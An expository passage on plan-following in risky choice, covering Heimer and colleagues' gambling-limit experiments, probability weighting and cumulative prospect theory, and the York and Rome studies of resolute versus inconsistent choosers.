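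A series of fair $10 tosses shows why such a plan appeals. A player who stops once he is $10 down or $30 up has a 25% chance of finishing ahead if the series is long enough, because his gains and losses must average zero: 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. The plan turns an even bet into a small chance of a large win. With the probability weights from the York example, he values one toss at −10 + 20 × 0.354 = −$2.93, so he refuses it. He values the plan at −10 + 40 × 0.268 = $0.72, so he starts playing.

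Suppose he loses the first toss. He planned to stop here, at −$10, but he could set new limits of $20 down and $20 up, measured from where he began. That new plan is worth −20 + 40 × 0.268 = −$9.28, which beats stopping, so he plays on. But the weights would make a new plan just as tempting after a win, so they don't explain why people cash in early. Heimer and colleagues find that they can explain the data only if people also judge results from a reference point, with each further dollar counting for less the further the result is from that point. He then stops after a win because another gain adds little, and continues after a loss because another loss hurts little. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known model of risky choice, includes both the weights and this declining sensitivity, and the economist Nicholas Barberis had derived this pattern from it in 2012.

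Binding limits kept people from breaking their plans and made more people willing to start. Heimer and colleagues take this as a sign that many participants foresaw that they would otherwise depart from their plans, as a sophisticated chooser would. Another group set limits that they could later ignore. They were just as willing to start, but most of them then broke their plans much as people without limits did. On Heimer and colleagues' reading, they overestimated how well they would keep to a non-binding plan. Setting limits may also have attracted people by drawing their attention to the chance of a large win, in which case the demand for binding limits is weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

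Whether binding limits left people better off depends on whether the plan or the later choice reflects what they want. In a further study, Heimer and colleagues reworded the decisions without changing their structure, and concluded that the plan is the better standard. By that standard, they estimate that departing from the plan leaves people worse off. Limits that a person can change, such as the brokerage's, may then do harm, because they draw people into risks they would otherwise have refused.

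### Resolve, error or indifference

These participants mostly failed to follow their plans, while many students in York and most subjects in Rome seemed to follow theirs. The results may differ because the researchers used different tests of whether someone followed a plan. Heimer and colleagues compared the limits people stated with their later behaviour. Hey and his co-authors never observed a plan, but inferred one from a model of each subject's preferences. They also never observed a subject wanting to abandon the plan, and keeping to a plan is resolute only if the subject wants to abandon it.

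A student who gambles after the draw may not care much whether she gets the £30 or the gamble. She had little reason to decide carefully. One student in five won the auction, which covered one tree in twelve, so on average her choices in any given tree had a 1 in 60 chance of affecting her pay. One way to check would be to offer a few extra pence for taking the £30, which should persuade someone who was indifferent but not someone determined to carry out a better plan.

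Students in the York experiment might also have wanted to look consistent. The computer showed all four trees of a set on one screen, with the same sums in each, so a student who noticed this could have chosen the gamble in every tree because changing her answer would seem foolish. Participants in the 1998 experiment could not make that comparison, and the timing of the choice did affect their decisions.

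People's errors in answering questions add to the uncertainty. Researchers can measure these errors by asking each question more than once and using true-and-error models to estimate preferences and error rates together. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* applies these models to decisions in several stages.

Sticking to a plan for a gamble is an easy task, even for a subject who really is resolute. In Rome, subjects had to wait at least 45 seconds before confirming the first division and at least 15 before confirming the second, and their only reason to abandon the plan was a different view of the odds. The potential addict has to refuse something he craves. In the Philippines, over half of the savers who set their own penalties missed their payments, even with money at stake.
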